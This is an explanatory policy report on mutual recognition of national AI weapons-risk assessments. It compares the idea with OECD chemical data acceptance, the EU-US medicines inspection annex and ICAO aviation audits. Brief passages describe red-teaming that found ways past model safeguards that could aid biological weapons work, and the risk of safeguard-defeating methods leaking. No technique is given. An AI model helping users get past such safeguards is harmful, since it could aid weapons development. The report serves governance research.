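# Mutual recognition of national AI weapons-risk assessments

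## What is a national AI weapons-risk assessment, and what would recognising one mean?

Several governments now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models to learn whether the models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapons. A national AI weapons-risk assessment consists of such tests and the conclusion a government body draws from them. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which states accept results or certificates from each other's territory without repeating the work. Governments already do this in some fields. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s Mutual Acceptance of Data system covers safety studies of chemicals. No such agreement is known for AI weapons risk.

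If a US company wants to offer Britain a model that a US agency has already tested, the British government can test it again, which takes time and needs the company's cooperation, or rely on the American result. A dispute in September 2026 came close to this situation. The White House asked two US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, as Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the US government dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of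 AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The dispute was about access, and nobody in these accounts suggested that Britain might skip its own tests and act on the American result. If Britain had done so, the United States would have been the issuing state, whose assessment body produces the finding, and Britain would have been the recognising state, whose government decides whether to accept it.

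### What the tests measure

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives a person to make or use weapons, compared with what that person could do without it. It depends on what the person already has and knows. An accurate summary of a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, and advice that would greatly improve a novice's chances may not help a specialist at all. Measured uplift also depends on the baseline the tester chooses. A tester who compares the model with an ordinary web search will find more uplift than one who compares it with last year's AI models, and neither has made a mistake.

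Evaluators rely on four kinds of test. The cheapest is the automated question set, in which a program puts many questions to the model and scores the answers. These tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they measure what the model knows, which a person may be unable to act on. For that reason, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed automated tests as a wide first pass, set to err towards false alarms, followed by a slower examination by human experts of any model that raised an alarm.

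In that slower examination, specialists work with the model over many exchanges, following up vague answers and judging whether its guidance is correct at the points where people without training usually fail. Much depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability before measuring it, for example through better instructions, access to software tools or repeated attempts. If testers do this badly, the model gets a low score and they may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

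Red-teaming of safeguards is a separate test of whether users can get past the refusals that developers train into their models and the filters they add on top. The UK institute found more than a dozen such vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5, all of which OpenAI fixed before release, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). She writes that the flaws would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. That is a strong claim for a short commentary, because a broken safeguard only gives a user access to the model's answers, and other tests measure how much those answers help.

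A controlled trial with human participants comes closest to measuring uplift as defined. Organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary resources, and set both the same harmless task that stands in for part of the dangerous one. The difference in the groups' performance is the uplift, at least for that task and those people. But trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Evaluators therefore often have to infer uplift from cheaper tests, and they have not agreed how. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, notes that there are no agreed evaluation methods even for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

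### From scores to a finding

A finding is a stated conclusion, based on tests, about whether a named model version reaches a defined threshold of weapons uplift. Someone has to choose that threshold. Much of the practice comes from company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. Every policy that METR examined for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons.

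Companies set different thresholds for weapons risk. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. That threshold covers roughly the same danger as CB-1 and is well below CB-2, so a model could correctly be rated "High" under OpenAI's policy and below CB-2 under Anthropic's. A foreign government told that a model "did not reach the threshold" learns very little unless it also knows which threshold was used.

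The same difficulty arises between countries. Khan, writing about the drafting of a single American law, notes that existing US and European practices (voluntary commitments, the EU's code of practice, several American state laws, the US testing body) do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Two governments that wanted to rely on each other's findings would have to align these, or agree on how to translate a finding against one threshold into a finding against the other.

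### Who produces findings today

Developers, national AI institutes and outside evaluators all test AI models. Developers test their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement to examine each other's commercially available models, according to a report that Rai (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outside evaluators include METR and the London start-up Apollo Research, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the main ones are all in the United States and the United Kingdom.

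These testers mostly depend on companies' permission. The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US arrangements are voluntary too.

Ten of the government bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. China is not a member, although it has set up its own institute, as have Germany, Brazil and Israel. The Network publishes guidance and runs joint tests, but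 members do not promise to accept one another's results. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that the founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement suggested activities such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations, but not recognising other members' results.

### How recognition differs from other cooperation

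Officials and companies use "recognition" loosely, so it helps to return to the example of the American model entering Britain and ask what the British institute would still have to do under each meaning.

If the two governments share information, Britain reads the American result and tests the model anyway, perhaps with a better idea of where to look. If they have common standards, both test in the same way, which makes their results comparable but saves neither side any work. In joint testing, they examine a model together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one such exercise, in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a group of institutes that checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Each participant could judge the work because it had taken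 part. Under mutual recognition, Britain would act on the American result without testing for weapons uplift itself.

Britain can act on a finding and still choose its own response. CSIS compares shared definitions to a measuring stick on which each country picks the point that suits its tolerance for risk. Two states could agree that a model reaches a given level of uplift, and one could then ban it while the other allowed sales to vetted customers.

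By this standard, most of what is now called mutual recognition does not qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades states, has a heading for "mutual recognition of certification". The indicators under it include whether the national accreditation body, which confirms that laboratories and certifiers are competent, has signed an international recognition arrangement, and whether the government has signed a memorandum or joint statement on AI with another country. A state could meet both without ever having accepted a foreign finding on weapons uplift. Developers have proposed something closer. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that countries experiment with mutual recognition agreements, and in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI looks forward to national institutions that share methods and "recognize trusted evidence". OpenAI does not say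 whether recognising evidence would mean giving up a second test.

### Why governments might want it, and why they might not

The simplest reason for mutual recognition is to avoid repeated testing. If all ten Network members required their own test before release, a developer would have to test each new model ten times. CSIS argued that making companies prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Scale AI, a US company that develops evaluations, announced a partnership with the US institute under which developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this arrangement, but it would still save developers from repeating tests.

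Expertise is also scarce. The French institute has published advice for evaluators on what to prioritise when time, computing power, access and skilled people are limited. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that institutes might specialise, with one concentrating on the help models give with biology and another on how models work internally. Specialisation is useful only if the other institutes rely on the specialist's results, which is a form of recognition. Anthropic noted in 2024 that certain national security tests involve classified material, which means that only some governments can run them well.

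Judging by the events of 2026, the strongest argument for recognition is access. When Anthropic held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos, as too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body that got to judge its safety, according to the CEPA article. Each additional tester adds another place where an unreleased model, or a method of defeating its safeguards, could leak, so developers have good reason to keep the number small, and their governments may require it. Earlier in the year the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. For most countries, the realistic alternative to a foreign finding before release may therefore be no finding.

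One large worry about recognition is that a wrong finding abroad could create a danger at home. Suppose American testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities and wrongly conclude that it gives little uplift. If Britain has agreed not to test, nobody there will be looking for the error, and a single capable user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A government tester found weaknesses in GPT-5 that remained after the developer's own work, which is some evidence that a second look is valuable. Governments also have to consider whose interests an issuing body serves. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The CEPA article reports that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on the companies' own claims.

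The worry is sound, but a second national test protects a country less than it seems to. Someone planning an attack in Britain can use a model sold elsewhere, whatever the British institute concludes about it. The main benefit of a British test is another chance to catch a mistake before the developer releases the model anywhere. That is a reason to have two or three independent tests of each model, but a much weaker reason to have ten.

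### Is any state bound to accept another's findings?

As of November 2026, no country appears to be obliged to recognise another's AI weapons-risk assessment. The closest agreement is the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", share sensitive reporting through intelligence channels, and explore coordinated evaluations. This covers recognition of security practices, and the announcement does not commit either country to accept test results. The Paris call for AI safety and security, signed by six countries and ten companies, commits the companies to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*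 notes that its enforcement is unclear and that neither the United States nor China has signed. The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission supervision of general-purpose models, so member states have little occasion to recognise one another's findings on them. The conclusion that no obligation exists rests on the absence of any known one, and an exception would most likely be in a general trade agreement, since many of these have chapters on product testing.

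A government can excuse a developer from a repeat test only if it requires a test in the first place, and neither Britain nor the United States does. China requires security assessments of some generative AI services before they open to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases. Until such proposals become law, a treaty on mutual recognition would have few compulsory tests to replace.

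## How do existing mutual recognition agreements work?

Governments require tests for chemicals, which they mostly don't do for AI. A company that sold one pesticide in several countries had to satisfy several regulators, and because test standards differed, laboratories could end up repeating the same study. Regulators also had reason to distrust the results, because in the 1970s some governments discovered that laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies (OECD, 2015). OECD members responded to both problems with Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by agreed methods and under agreed quality rules, regulators in the other countries must accept the study. The OECD describes this as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", which means that regulators must accept the data but can still reach their own conclusions about the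 chemical.

### Why a regulator can trust a laboratory it has never seen

For Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) to work, an official in Canada has to rely on test data from a laboratory in India that no Canadian inspector has visited. Four layers of rules and checks make this reasonable.

The OECD Test Guidelines come at the bottom. They are agreed methods for measuring particular properties of a chemical, with separate series for toxicity, environmental effects, residues in food crops and other areas. The OECD updates them regularly to keep up with science and regulators' needs, according to its page *Testing of chemicals*. If two laboratories follow the same guideline, a regulator can assume they were trying to measure the same thing in the same way.

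The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) cover how a laboratory plans, runs and records its work. They set out the duties of managers and quality assurance staff, and minimum standards for equipment, written procedures, raw data and archives. An inspector can use those records to check a study long after it ended. But GLP does not specify which test to use, so a laboratory can follow the Principles and still run the wrong experiment. MAD therefore requires studies to follow a Test Guideline as well as GLP.

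Each country then runs a monitoring programme, with inspectors who visit laboratories and audit individual studies. Most programmes do a full inspection every two or three years. Some countries assign this work to their national accreditation body, while Japan divides it among separate offices for pesticides, medicines, industrial chemicals and workplace chemicals.

Finally, inspectors from other countries evaluate each national programme. Two or three of them visit, read the programme's documents, and accompany its staff through a whole laboratory inspection. They report to the OECD's Working Group on Good Laboratory Practice, whose members include the heads of the national programmes. Each programme normally undergoes this on-site evaluation every ten years. Seven took place in 2022, including those of South Korea, India and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to the OECD's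 *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023). Switzerland was evaluated in November 2024, and the evaluators considered its programme compliant, according to the Swiss Notification Authority.

The evaluators judge a country's system of inspection, which changes much more slowly than the products it inspects. A ten-year cycle could therefore suit even AI, where a model may be obsolete in months, but only if the test methods were also fairly stable, and at present they are not.

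### What the three Council acts do

The OECD's governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding, but which members should do their utmost to follow. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system is based on three Council acts.

The 1981 act has a binding part and an advisory part, as the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains. Members must accept data that another member's laboratories produced under the Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The Council only recommends that members use those standards in their own testing, so a government can let its domestic laboratories work differently.

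In 1989 the Council added inspections. Its act required members to set up procedures for monitoring laboratories and limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries that had done so, according to a Government of Canada document. For the previous eight years, members had promised to accept one another's data without a binding common procedure for checking one another's laboratories.

The 1997 act lets countries outside the OECD join the Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement. Each country joins individually. In *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), a blog post from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), a British inspector reassured laboratories that foreign authorities would still accept their data after Britain left the European Union, because Britain had signed up in its own right.

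### Who must accept whose data

A non-member starts as a provisional adherent. Its government must accept studies from countries in the system, but those countries do not have to accept studies from its laboratories. Meanwhile, the country builds a monitoring programme, sends staff to OECD training courses and Working Group meetings, and observes evaluations of other countries. Once the programme is ready, a team visits. If the Working Group is satisfied, the Council can invite the country to become a full adherent. Once it does, the other countries must accept its studies too.

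OECD members have to pass an evaluation too. At least seven, including Chile, Iceland and Luxembourg, had not passed one when the OECD compiled an undated list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*.

| Country's status | Must it accept data from evaluated countries? | Must others accept its data? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD member, programme evaluated | Yes | Yes |
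| OECD member, programme not evaluated | Yes | No |
| Provisional adherent | Yes | No |
| Full adherent | Yes | Yes |

The duty has two further limits. First, a country's programme may cover only some products. Argentina's full adherence, for example, extends to industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other governments don't have to accept an Argentine study of a cosmetic. Second, the duty covers only laboratories in countries with an evaluated programme. Governments could refuse studies from a laboratory in a country outside the system even if German inspectors had visited it and found it excellent.

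All 38 OECD members take part, together with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Thailand joined most recently, in September 2020 according to OECD records. China and Russia do not take part. The participation of the seven non-members shows that recognition can extend well beyond allies when the subject is chemicals, though none of them is a strategic rival of the United States in the way China is.

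### What the system saves

The OECD's newer figure for annual savings is around EUR 410 million, in *Chemical safety and biosafety*. Other OECD pages still give EUR 309 million, and the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how that older figure was calculated.

The calculation starts from a world without MAD. After surveying companies in 2018, the OECD assumed that regulators in such a world would refuse 30% of foreign test data on industrial chemicals and 35% of data on pesticides and biocides, and that companies would have to repeat those tests. Pesticides dominate the result. About 11 new ones reach the market each year, each with some EUR 21.5 million of testing behind it, and companies sell them in an average of 3.5 world regions. Repeating 35% of the tests in the 2.5 additional regions would cost

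2.5 × 0.35 × 11 × EUR 21.5 million ≈ EUR 207 million,

which is two-thirds of the whole estimate. Savings on other chemicals and on shared paperwork bring the total to about EUR 318 million, and the OECD then subtracts EUR 8.4 million for running its chemicals safety programme. It also estimates that laboratories use about 33,000 fewer animals a year on new industrial chemicals.

The refusal rates are guesses, because nobody can observe the true ones. The OECD considers them conservative, since regulators rarely accept that much data from unfamiliar methods, but if the true rate for pesticides were half the assumed rate, the saving would fall by more than EUR 100 million. The estimate is more useful for showing that the saving comes from a handful of products with very expensive tests. Advanced AI models are also few, and the best tests of them are expensive.

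### One study, from laboratory to foreign regulator

Suppose a manufacturer needs a repeated-dose toxicity study, in which laboratory staff repeatedly give animals a chemical and look for harm. This is one of the more expensive tests, at about EUR 316,000, compared with roughly EUR 2,200 for a skin irritation study. The manufacturer hires a laboratory in India that the country's monitoring authority has inspected and found compliant for toxicity work.

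One scientist, the study director, takes responsibility for the study. Staff follow the Test Guideline while the laboratory's quality assurance team inspects the work. The final report identifies the chemical, including its purity and stability, and gives the methods, the results, any departures from the plan, and where the laboratory keeps its raw data and samples. The study director signs a statement on how far the study complied with GLP. The quality assurance team signs a statement that lists its inspections and confirms that the report matches the raw data.

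The manufacturer now submits the report to a regulator in Canada. The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) lists what officials should check. They look up the laboratory in the annual overviews that monitoring authorities post on a password-protected OECD site. They check that the name and address match the report, that the inspection covered the right kind of work, and that its date is close enough to the study. Most authorities accept an inspection up to three years after the study ended. Then the officials read the report itself. They should be suspicious of inconsistent results, an incomplete description of the methods, or a claim that staff worked "in the spirit of GLP".

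If something in the study looks wrong, the regulator contacts Canada's monitoring authority, which asks its Indian counterpart to audit the study. The regulator explains its concerns and helps decide how thorough the audit is. If the auditors find serious faults, Canada may reject the data. If the study is sound, Canada cannot ask anyone to repeat it.

### Accepting the data without accepting the decision

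Canada has now accepted the study, but it has not accepted any Indian judgment about the chemical. According to the OECD's 2015 answers, each government decides for itself how to interpret the results. Canadian officials may consider the same tissue damage more serious than Indian officials did. They may ask for different tests if they need more information or if results conflict, and may keep the product off the market. A government can also set aside a valid study if it does not use that kind of data in its assessments.

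Governments sometimes share conclusions about chemicals as well as test data. Under a separate OECD hazard assessment programme, they jointly assessed more than 1,000 chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Countries then used these assessments, which they had helped to write, in their own work, such as classification and labelling. MAD requires less agreement than this, which probably helps explain why so many countries could sign up to it.

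For AI, the same split would mean accepting another institute's test logs and scores but not its finding. If the American institute tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, it would send Britain a record of the exact model version, the tasks, the software tools and number of attempts allowed, the model's answers and the scores. Britain would accept this record as accurate and apply its own threshold to the results without repeating the test. If the model solved 60% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, American officials might place it below their level of concern and British officials might place it above theirs. Neither would breach the agreement, because it would not require them to use the same threshold.

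Accepting another country's test results while reaching one's own verdict is an attractive arrangement, but it is much harder to build for AI than for chemicals. In toxicology, the test guideline settles much of how staff run the study. In AI testing, one team's elicitation (its effort to draw out what a model can do) may produce a far higher score than another's from the same model on the same tasks. A British official who doubts the American verdict will often doubt the score as well, and being free to reject the verdict helps little if the score is too low because the testers did not try hard enough.

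MAD also leaves out the kind of evidence that matters most for AI weapons risk, because GLP does not cover studies with human subjects, such as controlled uplift trials with volunteers. Regulators who wanted to exchange the results of these trials would have to find rules elsewhere, perhaps in clinical research.

A toxicity report can go to a foreign regulator in full because it describes what a chemical does to animals. Transcripts from an AI weapons-risk test are harder to share because, if the model succeeded, they may contain the dangerous help it gave. The issuing state could send only the scores and archive the transcripts, as a laboratory does with its raw data, but the recognising state would then have to rely heavily on audits.

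Canada can also always ask for more tests, because a company that wants to sell there has a reason to supply them. Britain has no such leverage over an AI developer. If it accepted American data, found them worrying and wanted another experiment, it would need the developer's voluntary cooperation and perhaps the US government's permission.

### The 1998 agreement between the European Union and the United States

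Members of the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system share test methods, but the European Community and the United States kept their separate rules when they signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998. They tried instead to recognise each other's conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection and certification that show whether something meets stated requirements. The agreement took effect that December, with annexes for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and medicine factories. For telecommunications equipment, European bodies could certify products against American rules, and American bodies could certify them against European rules.

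The medicines annex covered government inspections of drug makers. Both sides require drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice, which sets rules on hygiene, equipment, quality control and records, and both send inspectors abroad to check. An Irish factory that exported to the United States could expect visits from both Irish inspectors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. Under the annex, each side would normally rely on the other's inspection reports.

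Before that could happen, each side had to find the other's inspection system equivalent. Procedures could differ, but the systems had to be comparable enough for an inspection and its report to show whether a factory met the importing side's requirements. The criteria covered legal powers, professional standards and conflicts of interest, management, the conduct of inspections, enforcement, and surveillance of products on the market. The parties gave themselves three years to reach these findings, with exchanges of information, joint training and joint inspections. When that period ended in late 2001, the FDA had not made the determinations needed to put the annex into operation, and both sides went on inspecting factories in each other's territory.

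The work was uneven from the start because the Europeans had one agency to assess, while the FDA had to assess fifteen member states, each with its own law, staff and habits. That number kept rising as the EU expanded, reaching 28 by 2013. Confidentiality was another obstacle, since an inspection report is of limited use to a foreign regulator if the agency that wrote it has to black out the trade secrets. The regulators also had little to lose if the effort failed. When the deadline passed, each agency kept relying on the inspections it already trusted, and the burden fell mostly on drug companies, which paid for duplicate visits.

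Progress came after 2012, when Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on foreign inspections if it judged that the foreign agency could carry out inspections that met US requirements. From 2014 the FDA sent observers to the EU's Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of another. It first watched auditors from Britain and Norway audit Sweden's inspectorate, and by early 2017 it had watched more than a dozen audits. Because European inspectors were already judging one another and the FDA could see how strictly they did so, it did not have to invent a way of judging each country. The European side assessed the FDA in turn, and the Commission concluded in June 2017 that the agency met the EU's standard. In August the two sides signed a commitment that allowed the FDA to share inspection reports without removing trade secrets.

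By then the parties had rewritten the annex and set a deadline of July 2019. The new annex began to operate on 1 November 2017, when the FDA recognised eight countries. The FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the signing but only about five after serious work began. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself, and the annex initially excluded some products, including vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

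This annex is a closer precedent than MAD for recognising an AI finding. Under MAD a regulator accepts a laboratory's measurements, whereas under the medicines annex the FDA accepts European inspectors' judgement of a factory, including their choice of where to look. The FDA still decides for itself whether to act against the factory or approve the drug. Reaching that point took two decades, even between close allies whose inspectors had long experience of visiting factories. A government that wanted to rely on a foreign institute's judgement of weapons uplift should expect to assess the institute in the same way, though the institute would be only a few years old and have far less of a track record.

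The two histories also suggest that a group should not assess its members in pairs. If each of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science assessed the other nine, the network would need 90 assessments. It would need only ten under a scheme like MAD's, in which one team visits each member and writes one report for everybody. The FDA ended up between these two approaches by observing Europe's own audits.

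### What both systems needed first

Regulators accept different things under MAD and the medicines annex, but both agreements depend on much the same conditions. AI weapons testing meets a few of these conditions, and meets most of those few only partly.

- Governments already required the test or inspection, so recognition relieved somebody of a real burden. For AI models, few such requirements exist yet.
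- Regulators had agreed what counted as a good enough method. MAD members did this with common guidelines, and the EU and the United States did it by judging whether different procedures gave adequate information. AI institutes have no agreed method for measuring weapons uplift.
- An outsider could reconstruct the work from the records. AI testing is partly there, because a computer can save every question, answer and score in an automated test. Governments have not agreed what a record must contain or who may read it.
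- A public body in each country was responsible for the quality of the work. AI testing comes nearest to meeting this condition, since all ten Network members have a government body in the field. But many of these bodies run tests themselves, whereas a GLP monitoring authority checks laboratories that other people run, so someone else would have to inspect the institutes.
- Foreign peers examined that body before anyone had to rely on it. No AI institute is known to have gone through an evaluation of this kind. Joint testing lets institutes see how their partners work, but nobody passes or fails.
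- Officials could exchange confidential material. Some allies, such as Britain and Canada, plan to do this for AI, but the Network as a whole has no known channel for weapons-related test logs.
- A government with doubts could ask for an audit, demand further tests or send its own inspectors. An AI institute can retest a model only while the developer cooperates and the developer's government does not object.

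## What would be recognised: a test result, a developer's process or a country's oversight system?

The OECD's chemicals agreement covers individual studies, and the medicines annex covers inspectors' reports on factories. Governments that wanted an agreement on AI weapons risk would have to decide what they were promising to accept. Britain, for example, could accept an American finding on one version of one model. It could approve the way a developer tests and safeguards its models, and then accept any model that passes that process. Or it could approve the whole American system, including the law, the testing body and the means of enforcement, and accept every model approved under it.

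Developers often update their models every few weeks, and a test result goes out of date with the next update. A developer's testing process may last a year, and a country's oversight system much longer. But recognising the oversight system would give Britain the least information about any particular model.

### A finding on one model version

To rely on a finding, British officials would need the American institute's full test record, the threshold it used, and confirmation of whether the safeguards were on during testing. The agreement would also need to define "version" carefully, because a developer can change what people can do with a model without changing the model itself, for example by connecting it to new software tools or loosening a filter.

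Officials would have to repeat this review for every version. A developer that updates every four weeks releases 13 versions a year, so with five such developers, the American institute would have 65 models to test each year and British officials would have 65 findings to read. At that pace, most findings would have to be based on automated question sets.

Recognition of single products works better when the product stays the same. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Electrotechnical Commission's system for electrical goods, in which testing bodies review one another and countries may not repeat a test. One kettle's test result can cover every kettle of the same design, perhaps for years, whereas an AI model's result covers its copies only until the next update.

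If Britain recognises a test result from the American institute and the result is wrong, Britain admits one dangerous model, and perhaps a few successors if testers carry the old result forward. That is a smaller error than wrongly recognising a developer's process or a country's oversight system. It is also easy to see when a test result is out of date, because the new version has no result yet.

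### A developer's testing process

Britain could instead examine how a developer decides that a model is safe. Its officials would read the company's thresholds and its rule for which updates get full tests. They would also check how many people and how much computing power the company devotes to elicitation, how it responds when someone gets past a safeguard, and who can stop a release. The most useful evidence would be records of past decisions, especially those made after inconvenient test results. Much of this is confidential, so officials would probably have to visit the company. A yearly review seems a reasonable minimum, with another whenever the company rewrites its safety policy or loses much of its testing staff.

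Other industries already certify companies' procedures. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that standards bodies combine certificates for a company's management system, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with assessments of individual products. It adds that the international networks through which countries accept one another's accredited certifiers still need to extend to AI. The product assessment matters more for weapons risk, because a company or a laboratory under GLP can follow its procedures perfectly and still run the wrong tests.

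A developer could also present its process as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe, and reuse most of the argument for each new model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds templates for such arguments hard to use across borders because governments emphasise different things, such as capability thresholds, access controls or human oversight. Without agreed tests, outsiders also struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence.

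A mistake in judging a developer's process affects every model the company releases until somebody notices. The company also has a strong incentive to class an update as minor, because that avoids a delay. British officials would therefore be relying on the judgement of the company, which gains most from a favourable answer.

### A country's oversight system

Governments have long assessed one another's oversight of aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic services. Its auditors check eight elements: aviation law, detailed regulations, a responsible authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

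ICAO's audits of 2022 to 2024 used a list of 790 questions, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. A country's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. A country with 530 satisfactory answers to 780 applicable questions would score 68%, which was about the world average at the end of 2024. On average, countries did best on aviation law, at 78%, and worst on resolving safety problems, at 57%. An assessor who judged a country's AI oversight only by its statutes could rate it much too highly.

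The average can also hide a single dangerous gap, so ICAO flags the worst problems separately. At the end of 2024, nine of these "significant safety concerns" were unresolved in six countries, including Russia (ICAO, 2025).

The scores go out of date. ICAO used to audit every country on a six-year cycle, which was costly and gave all countries the same attention (Donoghue, 2010, *A New Approach*). Since 2013 it has monitored countries continuously and chosen where to send auditors according to risk. Only 159 countries received any audit or other check in the programme's latest ten years of data. Nigeria was audited in 2016 and not again until 2023, BusinessDay reported. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, scores had risen in 50 cases and fallen in 39, and the falls averaged 15 points. Where scores fell, an approval based on the earlier audit would have outlasted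 the conditions that justified it. Countries can also put off auditors, and ICAO rescheduled ten activities at the host's request between 2022 and 2024.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or carry a US airline's code on their flights, using the same eight elements. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating covers a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the airlines themselves. Category 1 means that the authority meets ICAO standards and Category 2 that it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing flights but cannot add new ones. The *IASA Program* (2025) list had China in Category 1 in April 2025, so a technical rating can survive political rivalry, at least in this field.

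In *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the FAA concluded that its rating of a country's aviation oversight becomes unreliable after two years unless the two authorities keep working together on actual flights or on fixing known faults. It had previously left inactive countries on the list for four years. It also analyses the risk for every listed country at least once a year. It rewrote its definitions because the public had taken a rating to mean that the FAA oversaw every airline in the country. A government that approved another's AI oversight should expect people to make a similar mistake and assume that it had vouched for the models.

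Aviation became much safer over the decades in which these programmes grew. ICAO credits its audits along with better technology and other measures, but nobody can tell from the accident figures how much each contributed. The FAA points out that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, whereas 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. That is encouraging, but the agency drops inactive countries from the list, so the two figures may describe different groups.

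Aviation regulators have the further advantage that crashes and near misses happen often enough to show them where oversight is weak. Weapons attacks that depended on an AI model would be rare and might come without warning, so poor AI oversight could look sound for years. Assessors would also struggle to see the relevant rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left national security out of its comparison, partly because governments often don't publish rules in that area, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. If assessors wrongly approve a country's oversight system, the error applies to every developer in that country.

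### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose laws meet agreed minimum standards and whose regulators can enforce them. Each government would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the operators of large data centres. The IAIO would examine the national regulators, which would oversee the companies. A country without the money or expertise to oversee its own companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them.

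The proposal would be enforced through trade. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues support this approach by citing research finding that international treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims. The IAIO could go further and make these restrictions a condition of each member's own certificate. Countries usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a violator, but under this rule a country that failed to join in would lose its certificate, so enforcement would become the default. The weakness is that one important market could leave and prompt others to follow.

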